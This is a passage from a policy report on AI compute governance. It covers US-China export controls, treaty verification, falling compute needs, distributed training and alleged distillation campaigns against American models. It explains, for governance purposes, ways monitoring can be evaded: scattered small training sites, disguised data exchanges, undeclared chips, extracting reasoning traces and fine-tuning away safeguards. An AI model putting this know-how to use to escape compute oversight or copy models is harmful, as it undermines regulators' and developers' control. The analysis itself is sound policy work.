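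Much of the disagreement comes from treating two kinds of export control as one. Refusing to sell finished chips gives Chinese developers a reason to buy from Huawei, while refusing to sell lithography machines and memory limits how many chips Huawei can deliver. Evidence that controls have split the supply chain mostly concerns the ban on chips, and evidence that they have preserved it mostly concerns the bans on machines and memory. A government could therefore keep strict controls on machines and memory while selling some chips, which has roughly been American policy on the H200 since January 2026.

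Selling chips to China would increase its compute much more than it would increase the American government's knowledge of that compute, since American officials still could not inspect Chinese data centers without the Chinese government's consent. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses its compute without a know-your-customer scheme or something similar.

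### Beijing's own chokepoint

China's supply chain is concentrated too. SMIC is the leading fab company, and Epoch AI assumes that CXMT makes ten times as much high-bandwidth memory as XMC, the second-largest Chinese source. Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba are expanding their own chip designs, but they compete with Huawei for the same memory. Like Washington, Beijing could monitor its developers through their suppliers. It could compare SMIC's wafers with CXMT's memory stacks to count chips, and then ask its cloud companies who uses them. Beijing also has direct authority over the developers.

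The Chinese government already seems to deal directly with AI developers. According to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report republished by AsiaOne, Chinese authorities had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The government then published draft export controls on October 16, 2026, covering 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI.

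China's draft export controls would ban some AI exports and restrict others. Companies could not export the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, or AI agents built for defense and critical infrastructure. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would restrict exports of models with at least 2 trillion parameters or certain world-leading capabilities. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both have more than 2 trillion parameters. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) lists designs for stacked AI chips among the restricted items, and *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) mentions large-scale computing clusters.

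The exemptions are wide. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites, apps and APIs, and the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Chinese companies that run their own data centers abroad would get simplified licensing. The comment period closed on November 15, but exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day of publication.

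These rules cover what leaves China, so a developer who trained a huge model and kept it in the country would have nothing to register. The parameter test is also a poor measure of scale. At six FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 1.9 trillion parameters trained on 40 trillion tokens takes 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and falls under the limit, while a model with 2 trillion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes about a quarter as much compute and does not. The capability test might catch the first model, but the Chinese government would need information from the developer to apply either test.

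Foreign governments would see these registrations only if Beijing shared them, but they can observe buildings by satellite. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite images, a model of cooling equipment and company disclosures to estimate that a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia holds 81,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* concluded that one building was running in August 2026, partly because the image showed the colored streaks that moving cooling fans leave. If the data center's chips reached a third of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, it could complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about six weeks, but satellite images would not show whether it had done so.

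### What an agreement would need

In September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to AsiaOne. An agreement to limit training would require far more. Each government would have to declare its data centers and chips, let the other compare those declarations with factory records, admit inspectors, and show what the chips were doing.

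Scher and Thiergart, then both at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), assessed methods for doing this, assuming the cheater is a well-funded state. Their estimates date from November 2024.

| Method | When it could work | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors count chips and install cameras | Immediately | Access to data centers |
| Slow data links between groups of chips | Soon, with minor changes to existing technology | Access, but not to code |
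| A secure processor beside each chip | Under two years to design and test, then fitted to existing chips | Protection against tampering by a state |
| Chips report their own location | After chip security improves | A secret key that nobody can extract |
| Inspectors rerun samples of declared work | After long preparation | A data center that both sides trust |

They concluded that most methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often substitute for missing technology. The two years estimated for secure processors have nearly passed, but Ansari's 2026 review still listed such hardware among mechanisms that need research and development.

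Limiting data links is one of the more promising ideas because a group of chips has to send out far more data to join a large training run than to answer users. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to the outside. Answers to users are short pieces of text, so 10 megabytes a second would be ample. To join a larger training run, the group would have to send out its adjustments to the model at every training step. For a trillion parameters at two bytes each, that is 2 terabytes, which would take more than two days to send. Training methods that exchange less data would make this limit less effective.

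Inspectors would not have to verify every job. They could add up the chip-hours they had verified and check whether the remainder was enough for a violation. A site with 20,000 H100s has 43 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors verified 95% of them, the chips could perform about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the remaining hours, at 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic. That would be enough verification to enforce a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP at this site. To enforce a limit of 10²⁴, inspectors would need to verify more than 98%. Unverified hours at different sites could also add up to a violation.

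### A treaty with a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a full treaty at MIRI. Its purpose is to stop anyone from building AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until it is safe to do so, which they think could take decades. An executive council, at first only the United States and China, would govern it. The main limits are:

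- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no new training. DeepSeek-R1, at about 4 × 10²⁴, would have been illegal.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP:** training only with approval and monitoring.
- **Below 10²² FLOP:** no restrictions.
- **More than 16 H100-equivalents in one place:** only in monitored facilities.

Intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips through supply chain records, electricity use, whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Monitors would track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips, and tamper-resistant hardware might later reduce the need for it. The treaty also restricts some AI research and provides for sanctions against countries that stay out.

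The chip limit fits the upper threshold much better than the lower one. At 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²². Someone with $500,000 of unmonitored chips could therefore break the approval rule many times a year, and inspectors would have to find out some other way.

Scher and colleagues believe their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it now, but they acknowledge that the political will does not exist, that the plan would give up the American lead in AI, and that inspections could leak secrets. Other designs rely more on chip factories or existing national agencies. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes combining a global chip registry with production quotas, borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties.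 Under the proposal in *Keep the Future Human* (2023), every country that hosts advanced chipmaking would negotiate the agreement, and operators would report their compute to both a national agency and an international one.

### Military sites, hidden chips and distrusted hardware

Neither government would probably welcome foreign inspectors into a military data center, but exempting military data centers would undo a strict treaty. An exempt site with 20,000 H100s could pass 10²⁴ FLOP in about a day and a half. As a compromise, the treaty could cap the number of chips each military may hold and have inspectors count them at the factory, but with a limit as low as 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would have to be very small.

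Undeclared chips would cause similar trouble. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find and could train a model together even if each were small. But tracking chips from the factory would miss those already sold, including those smuggled into China. Outside estimates of Chinese production are also too rough for a treaty. Epoch AI's upper estimate of Huawei's 2026 output is about 6% of Nvidia's output and roughly half a million H100-equivalents above Epoch's central estimate. Inspectors would need production records from SMIC and CXMT, as well as from TSMC and the foreign memory makers.

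American inspectors would also have little reason to trust reports from Huawei chips, as would Chinese inspectors with Nvidia chips. Location checks depend on each chip's secret key, and a government could order its own chip designer to keep copies of the keys. Inspectors could avoid part of this problem by bringing their own probes to measure electric current, though experiments with these probes have so far used only Nvidia chips. Interviews and protection for whistleblowers require no trust in hardware, and Scher and Thiergart expect both to be effective.

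Even a treaty that overcame these problems would need regular revision. Scher and colleagues expect that by the time an agreement took effect, better algorithms and data would make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable, perhaps much more so. Their draft therefore restricts research as well as chips.

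## Falling compute needs: better algorithms, longer running and scattered training

Each year, developers can train equally capable models with less compute. This loosens any fixed limit on training compute and weakens supplier monitoring, which works by noticing large users of compute. Developers can also get more out of a finished model by running it for longer, and they can split training among sites too small to attract attention.

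### How fast training needs fall

Algorithmic efficiency is how little compute it takes to reach a given level of capability. If a capability takes C FLOP today and the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes:

C ÷ gᵗ

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of g from 3 to 60. The table applies three values of g to a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. At an assumed 40% utilization in 16-bit arithmetic, each H100 performs about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The last column uses 760 H100s, the number at which the November 2026 BIS rule starts to apply.

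| Yearly factor | FLOP needed after three years | H100s needed to finish in 90 days | Time on 760 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 10 years |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 141 days |
| 10 | 10²³ | 32 | 4 days |
| 60 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 1 (done in 13 days) | 25 minutes |

At a factor of 3, the developer would still need a sizable cluster, and a cloud company would know who had rented it. At a factor of 10, four eight-chip servers would be enough, and a buyer that small would stay under every threshold discussed so far except the 16-chip limit in MIRI's draft treaty. At a factor of 60, anyone with one chip could do it in two weeks.

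Hardware is also getting cheaper. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computation as the year before. Even if better algorithms cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by only a factor of 3 a year, the cost of reaching that capability would fall almost fourfold a year.

### Why the estimates disagree

The low estimate comes from a 2024 study of 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that the study found the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. The study covered only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text.

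The high estimate comes from Aaron Scher of MIRI, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Scher grouped models released from 2023 to 2025 by their average score on ten benchmarks, or standard tests. For each score, he tracked the least training compute any model had used to reach it. This method also captures some of the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The median fall in compute across score levels was a factor of 16 a year, and an average using weights Scher chose was a factor of 57.

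Results for single score levels ranged from about 2 to 30,000. The trends steeper than 60 each covered about a year or less, so extending them for three years, as the table does, is a strong assumption. One commenter suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were responsible for the result. Scher removed both, which lowered the average to 44 and left the median at 16. The commenter still thought the method overstated progress, partly because developers increasingly tune models to do well on benchmarks, but predicted a roughly 13-fold fall over the following year.

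Scher measured how fast developers catch up with an ability that already exists. Improvement at the frontier may be slower, because developers who are catching up know the result is possible and can train on a stronger model's output. The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, according to figures in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, but this reflects cheaper hardware and companies' pricing decisions as well as better algorithms.

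Comparing individual models can give absurd estimates of how fast compute needs fall. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that this implies compute needs fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, per year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared many models directly and got factors from 2 to 400, with a median of about 10, but described the method as quite unreliable.

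Some of the gains may also appear only in large training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known innovations from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Their results, combined with estimates from other research, explained less than a 100-fold improvement at small scale.

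Most of the improvement that Gundlach and colleagues could explain at larger scales came from two changes whose benefit grows with compute: the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which underlies today's language models, and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it learns from. In their experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If most progress works this way, a developer with 32 chips will not get the efficiency gains that researchers have measured in large runs. But Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to 10²³ FLOP from experiments that used at most about 10¹⁸.

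Better training data explains another part of the progress. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes an experiment that paired model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. Over the whole period, better data reduced compute needs 12-fold and better designs reduced them 3.7-fold. The combined improvement was only 1.57-fold a year, but the experiment used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP per run and left out reinforcement learning and text written by other models. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that data has been the main source of progress in practice too. Anyone can download a better public dataset, so these gains should reach small developers more easily than gains that depend on scale.

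Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that overall efficiency improves by a factor of around 10 a year, with an 80% chance that the factor lies between 2 and 50. Even 10 is hard to explain fully, because it would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier and is not very different in design. Still, 10 is a sensible planning figure for how fast others can catch up with an existing capability.

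### Who reaches a new ability first

The main reply to worries about efficiency is that large developers benefit from it too. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect is that more people can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect is that everyone, including the company that spends the most, gets better performance for the same spending.

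For example, a leading developer might train with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and a small one with a thousandth of that. If the small developer's budget stayed the same, it would match the leader's current model after:

t = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(g)

That is 6.3 years if g is 3, three years if it is 10, and 20 months if it is 60. By then the leader will also have improved. If both developers became 10 times as efficient each year, the leader would still have a thousandfold advantage after three years, even if it bought no more chips, and it would probably buy many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts growth in the training compute of the largest models at about fivefold a year.

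Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* lists three ways for a lab with little compute to compete: inventing better methods and data faster than its rivals, copying their innovations, and training on their models' output. Only the first gives it a chance of overtaking them.

Data on real models fit both effects. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the training compute of the best models had grown about 5,000-fold. But the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell 50-fold. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold.

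A regulator that watches the largest clusters will therefore probably be watching the developers who first reach a dangerous ability. It then has some time to prepare before others can reproduce that ability, perhaps by having software companies use the leading models to find and fix security flaws. But the regulator has to know that the ability exists, which it cannot learn from a cloud company's records.

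The leader's advantage also does little to protect anyone once a dangerous ability has spread. A model that can help design a pathogen is just as dangerous when a better model exists. Pilz and colleagues warn that attackers may keep a large advantage in biotechnology even against defenders with better models. A leader can also lose its advantage if performance has a ceiling, because more compute adds little once its models are near that ceiling.

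### Gaining ability by running longer

Inference scaling can improve a trained model's answers by using more compute on each question, for instance by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning or produce many answers and choose the best. OpenAI showed in 2024 that its o1 model scored higher on a difficult mathematics test as it used more compute per question.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rough rule for comparing the two uses of compute. Each tenfold increase in inference is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in pretraining. If someone takes a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP and runs it with 10,000 times the usual compute, the calculation is:

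24 + (0.7 × 4) = 26.8

The model would perform roughly like one trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, though its training used only a tenth of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk.

Using a model this way is practical for a few important questions but expensive for a public service. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an ordinary answer of 1,000 tokens takes 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. An answer with 10,000 times the compute takes 2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about 83 minutes on an H100 at 40% utilization. An eight-chip server could produce around 140 such answers a day. A company producing a million a day would need about 58,000 H100s, enough for suppliers to notice.

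Ord expects inference scaling to help most with tasks whose solutions are easy to check, such as some mathematics and programming. He also notes that many methods stop helping beyond a certain amount of compute. That limit has been rising, and OpenAI's o3 could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model at the time.

Training thresholds miss these gains because they count only the compute used in training. Adding inference to the count would be awkward, since a model's legal status would then depend on how each user ran it. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed 20 ways to oversee inference directly. It found that 15 already have some commercial technology behind them, but that none of the 20 is adequate against a state determined to evade it.

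Developers can also make the gains from inference permanent. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, using a search program that looked many moves ahead. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search favored, and repeated the process with the improved model. Ord thinks a similar loop might produce explosive growth in the abilities of other models. A cloud company hosting such a loop could see a lot of inference and comparatively little training.

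### Training across many small sites

In distributed training, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then exchanges only the accumulated changes with the other sites.

For a model with 72 billion parameters, one set of changes at two bytes per parameter is 144 gigabytes, which takes 19 minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. If each training step took ten seconds and the sites exchanged changes after every step, they would spend 99% of their time waiting. Exchanging changes every 500 steps instead would cut that to less than a fifth of their time, and compressing the changes would reduce the delay further.

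Lidin and colleagues, whose work Barnett cites, trained a model of this size, Covenant-72B, over the internet and published the results in 2026. Training it on about 1.1 trillion tokens took 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the six-FLOP rule. The run appears to be the largest published of its kind, and it used about a thousandth of the compute of Grok 4. About 150 H100s could do the same computation in three months.

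Training a frontier model this way would still be very difficult. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days would need 2,000 sites of 16 H100s each, all running reliably and in secret. But if the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold a year, two such sites could reach the same capability three years later, which makes distributed training and better algorithms more worrying together than separately.

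*Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* notes that customer checks usually apply only above a compute threshold, so small sites could also avoid them. Internet providers could search for the regular exchanges of data between sites, but Barnett expects a competent developer might disguise these exchanges.

Barnett also mentions the possibility of limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters. This could work because every site in the method described here must hold a complete copy of the model. At 16 bytes per parameter, a model the size of Covenant-72B needs the memory of 15 H100s, so it would just fit at a site that complied with MIRI's 16-chip limit. The trillion-parameter model from the earlier example would not.

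### Hooker's critique, two years later

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (July 2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker called the thresholds of the time shortsighted and likely to fail. Small models were beating much larger ones, developers were improving models in ways that added little or nothing to training compute, and nobody could reliably predict which abilities would appear at which scale. The rules also left basic questions open, such as how to count compute when a system combines several models.

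Her point about improvements outside training has held up best. OpenAI announced o1 about two months later, and inference scaling soon became a standard way to make models more capable. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into the later stages of training a smaller model. Regulators therefore can't assume that a company's newest flagship model used the most training compute.

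The claim that compute is a poor guide to ability has less support at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that compute accounted for 77% of the performance of the best model in the first part of their data and 88% for GPT-4.5, the best in the last part. But their data end before GPT-5. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replied to critics that the frontier language models had consistently been those trained with the most compute, even if some small models beat larger ones.

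Some of Hooker's examples are also weaker than they look, because they compare parameters instead of training compute. Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. But Llama was trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on 3.5 trillion, so Falcon used only about five times as much training compute.

Hooker objected that the American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covered only hypothetical systems, because no model in use had reached it. At least three have passed it since, so that objection no longer applies. Her warning that fixed numbers go out of date looks stronger. A fixed threshold covers more models each year, as Kumar and Manning forecast, but the models it misses also become more capable as algorithms and inference scaling improve.

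Her solution was to examine the top 5 to 10% of each year's models, ranked on an index of several measures of risk. Suppliers could provide only one of those measures, compute. To rank the models on tests of biological or hacking ability, a regulator would need the models themselves or test results from their developers.

### Is the window closing?

Barnett, who works at MIRI, argues that governments may lose the ability to restrain AI through hardware before they decide to do so. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so governments have to act before a dangerous model exists. Afterward, they could not easily control every small cluster able to run it, or verify that its developer had deleted every copy.

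Better algorithms make monitoring compute harder each year. Governments would have to keep lowering the training threshold and monitor ever smaller clusters, while more chips spread around the world. If one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model, controlling compute would probably become infeasible. Barnett considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse and expects no clear warning before it is too late. He therefore wants governments to prepare now by tracking chips, keeping chipmaking concentrated and steering small buyers toward cloud services. He would also require developers to report what their models can do, so that governments know when to act.

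How long this monitoring can work depends heavily on g, the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. An H100 running for a year at 40% utilization performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. If a capability takes 10²⁶ FLOP today, a year on that one chip would be enough to produce it in 8.2 years if g is 3, in 3.9 years if it is 10, and in 2.2 years if it is 60. Automated AI research could shorten all three times.

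Barnett would be wrong if efficiency gains mostly depended on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case in which better algorithms help only if a developer has enough compute to use them. Progress would then stall without more chips, and small clusters would stay weak. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues offer some evidence that efficiency gains depend on scale.

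He could also be wrong about timing if progress slowed. Most of the text collections tested in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* were different selections from the same archive of web pages, and developers can't keep improving their selections from a fixed archive indefinitely. Text written by other models might make up for that limit, but the experiment did not test this.

Hardware controls would also last longer if dangerous uses required so much inference that only large clusters could support them, which Barnett accepts is possible. Losing control of an old capability would matter less if defenses against it improved before it spread. That is plausible for software flaws but harder to count on for biological weapons.

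The strongest evidence for Barnett's view comes from Mertens and colleagues, who found that the compute major developers needed to reach one score fell 50-fold, from about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP to 2.5 × 10²¹. Large efficiency gains therefore do reach small training runs. But the score was only 15% after a correction for guessing, and nobody knows whether the compute needed for dangerous abilities will fall at the same rate. Some of the reduction may also have come from training small models on the output of larger ones, which a developer can do only if someone else has already built the larger model and the developer can get its output.

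## Copying a model's abilities: distillation and downloadable weights

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the output of a stronger one, the teacher. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Distillation weakens supplier monitoring because a student can gain abilities without its developer using the compute needed to develop them from scratch. The developer's chip-hours are then a poor measure of what its model can do.

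### How a student learns from a teacher

1. The developer starts with a base model that it has trained or downloaded.
2. It gives the teacher a large number of questions and tasks.
3. It saves the teacher's answers, preferably with the reasoning behind them, and discards any that fail a check.
4. It trains the student to predict the saved answers one token at a time, just as it would train on any other text.

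In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt a hard problem many times before it finds a method that works, and every attempt uses compute. In distillation, the teacher model has already done this search, and the student model imitates the result.

In its January 2025 paper on its reasoning model R1, DeepSeek compared distillation with reinforcement learning. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B, a downloadable model from Alibaba, on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1. The fine-tuned model solved 72.6% of the problems in a high-school mathematics contest, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same base model solved 47% after a long course of reinforcement learning instead.

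DeepSeek did not report the compute for the fine-tuning, but the six-FLOP rule gives a rough figure. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, the total was:

6 × (3.25 × 10¹⁰) × (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 1.6 × 10²¹ FLOP

An eight-chip H100 server could do that in under a week. Training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly 2,500 times as much. The student needed so little compute only because others had already trained both the teacher and the base model. Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, almost as much as R1.

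Compute thresholds work poorly for distilled models. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, but for a distilled model this includes only the compute used to run the teacher model, not to train it. A developer who obtains the teacher's answers over the internet may not know how large the teacher is.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of copying Claude without permission. It counted more than 16 million exchanges (each a request and the model's reply) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

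The counts in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026), published in September, were much higher. The last column shows each total divided by the length of the period.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
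| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection. Anthropic also named SenseTime, which it said had bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude.

In a February 12 memo to the House Select Committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI also said that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions. DeepSeek did not immediately respond to Reuters (*OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*, The News). Google and xAI have made similar accusations against Chinese companies, as Mahmood (2026) noted in written testimony to the same committee in April.

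Outsiders can check little of this. They can compare the dates of a campaign with a company's product releases, but they can't see the account data and network addresses behind each attribution unless Anthropic shares them. Anthropic says industry partners corroborated some of its findings. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it used the February disclosure to argue for export controls, which it has long supported.

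The counts are also hard to reconcile. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that Anthropic, in a June letter to lawmakers, attributed 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made through more than 25,000 accounts between April 22 and June 5. The September total is five times as large and covers an overlapping period, yet one of the two main groups of accounts described in September had nearly 5,000 accounts. Both sets of figures could be right, but outsiders can't tell how they fit together.

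The NSA, CISA and FBI backed the main accusation in a joint advisory in September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. It names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the copied data.

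The advisory's dates contain at least one error or unexplained inconsistency. It lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but Anthropic released that model in September 2025, eight months after R1 came out. The entry may refer to later versions of DeepSeek's models. Even so, the discrepancy is a reason to want the evidence published in more detail.

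Even a perfect count of exchanges would not show how much they improved the student. The best evidence on this comes from Anthropic's own experiments, as reported by 许 (2026) in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, but only 71.8% when trained on summaries of it.

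Developers have therefore concentrated on protecting their models' reasoning. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new safeguards cut the data that distillers collect by around 90 to 99%. OpenAI described its own defenses in *Combatting adversarial distillation* on November 20. O'Shei's *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. O'Shei objects that hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for paying users to notice when an AI agent has stopped following instructions.

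These defenses cannot recover what distillers have already collected, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers the trade in other people's conversations much harder to stop than direct copying. A distiller can also switch to a less protected model, as Anthropic says Zhipu did when it gave up on copying Claude Fable's hacking skills and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model.

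### What governments have done

The US government has mostly issued warnings. In April, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote a memo on foreign distillation campaigns. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, he was concerned that such campaigns let foreign companies strip out a model's security protections. The government promised to share information, help develop best practices and explore ways to hold foreign companies accountable. Uren found these promises feeble, since the last one committed the government only to exploring.

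Stronger measures have stalled. An interagency panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) notes that the administration had still not blacklisted anyone over distillation by mid-October. China has threatened countermeasures if the United States tries to constrain Chinese models.

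The US House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act without objection. The bill would create a public list of companies that carry out distillation attacks. Critics quoted in a Taiwanese news report, *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026), say the government could list a company based on an AI developer's disclosures, without independent evidence. They also object that the bill defines an attack partly by whether it broke the developer's terms of service, which the developer writes and can change.

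This objection is serious because the accuser would often be a competitor of the accused. Publishing a summary of the evidence for each listing, as the critics propose, would help. The bill was not yet law in mid-November, when *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026) urged Congress to pass it. A separate bipartisan bill would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to write guidance on countering distillation (CyberScoop, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, 2026).

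Uren doubts that any measure short of an outright ban would work. Distillers buy access to American models from the same resellers as Chinese students, professors and programmers, often at 70 to 90% below the official price. These other customers would keep the resellers in business even if every AI company stopped buying.

### Whose records show the copying

The evidence of these campaigns was in the logs of the model being copied, so that model's developer is best placed to detect them. No chip registry or location check would have revealed any of them. Anthropic spotted MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. A regulator told of this promptly would have learned that a model was coming, and something about its likely abilities, without any information about MiniMax's chips. Anthropic also found from its logs that Alibaba was using Claude for research on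 the design of Alibaba's own models.

A cloud company that rented chips to the student's developer would see much less. Suppose the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba averaged 5,000 tokens each. They would come to about 755 billion tokens, or some three terabytes of text, an unremarkable upload. Training a student with one trillion parameters on all of it once would take:

6 × 10¹² × (7.55 × 10¹¹) ≈ 4.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP

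At 40% utilization, this would occupy about 1,500 H100s for 90 days. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token and would need less compute. The cloud company would record the customer and the chip-hours, and a good workload classifier might recognize the work as training. If the chips were abroad and the customer Chinese, the cluster would also be about twice the size at which the November BIS rule applies. But the records would not show that the text came from Claude. The run would look modest, at less than a twentieth of 10²⁶ FLOP, and a regulator would probably underestimate the resulting model's abilities.

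Cloud companies can see more when they sell access to the model being copied, because they have the customer's identity and payment details. Anthropic found that some of the copying ran through third-party cloud platforms. The security agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and resellers to compare their records, since distillers spread their requests among several of them. Know-your-customer checks could make those comparisons more useful if they cover people who buy a model's answers as well as people who rent chips.

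Developers have a conflict of interest here too, because distillers are paying customers. Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by refusing them trillions of tokens of traffic. A developer short of money might look less hard for distillers. And if the model being copied is one that anyone can download, the developer has no logs to check.

### Downloadable weights

An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes the parameters, also called weights, for anyone to download. Anyone who downloads the model doesn't have to train it and needs compute only to run it, or for light fine-tuning that can remove its safeguards. The developer cannot take the model back or see how people use it.

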